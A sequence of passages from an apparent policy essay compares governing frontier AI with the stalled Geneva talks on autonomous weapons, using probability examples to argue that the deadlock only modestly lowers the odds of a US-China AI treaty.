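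Frontier AI should be easier to govern than autonomous weapons in two respects. First, dozens of countries can build autonomous weapons, but only a few companies can train a frontier model, and most of them are American or Chinese, so an agreement between those two governments could cover most of the field. Second, an AI agreement could avoid the consensus rule of the Geneva talks, which require all 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to agree. If each party independently had a 1% chance of objecting, all 128 would agree only 28% of the time, while two would agree 98% of the time. Real governments don't decide independently, and the two that matter most for AI distrust each other, but requiring consensus among so many parties still makes agreement harder.

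The owner of a frontier model also has more to fear from losing control of it than an army has from losing control of a drone. Governments that believe this danger is real therefore have a selfish reason to want limits.

Frontier AI has much more commercial value than autonomous weapons, which makes agreement harder. An army that gives up one kind of drone can usually buy another, while a country that slows frontier AI may lose revenue, medical advances and military strength at once. But governments have more practice restraining companies than restraining their own armed forces. They already require tests and licenses for drugs and aircraft, and some US states have passed laws on frontier AI without waiting for a treaty.

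The critic also worried that a weapons treaty might use up the goodwill governments need for agreements on more dangerous technology. The essay's author thought that each agreement would make the next one easier. Nuclear history supports the author to some extent, since the test ban, the Outer Space Treaty and the NPT were signed within five years of each other. But all three negotiations succeeded, and the Geneva talks have not yet produced an agreement to build on.

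### How much the Geneva record should change expectations

A deadlock in a forum where agreement is difficult is weak evidence against agreement elsewhere, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, before considering the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, someone saw a 20% chance of a binding agreement on frontier AI between the United States and China within ten years. The Geneva talks were likely to deadlock either way, so suppose the chance of deadlock was 70% if such an AI agreement is coming and 90% if it isn't. The deadlock should then lower the estimate from 20% to about 16%.

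Someone who considers the two problems very similar might replace the 70% with 30%, which would lower the estimate to 8%. Differences in who has the technology, who would suffer from an accident and who can block a deal make the smaller drop more reasonable. A binding protocol in Geneva would have been much more informative because it was less likely. With the first set of numbers, it would have raised the estimate from 20% to 43%.

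The most relevant part of the Geneva record is the behavior of the United States, which any serious agreement on frontier AI would have to include. It opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons even when a proposed text mostly repeated law it already accepts. The Trump administration's AI policy shows the same preference for non-binding commitments, with a voluntary testing procedure and an accord that is only "morally binding". That policy and American conduct in Geneva are therefore not entirely separate reasons for pessimism.

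The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons should lower expectations for an AI treaty negotiated under the same consensus rule, but hardly lower them for domestic laws, which don't need a rival's consent.
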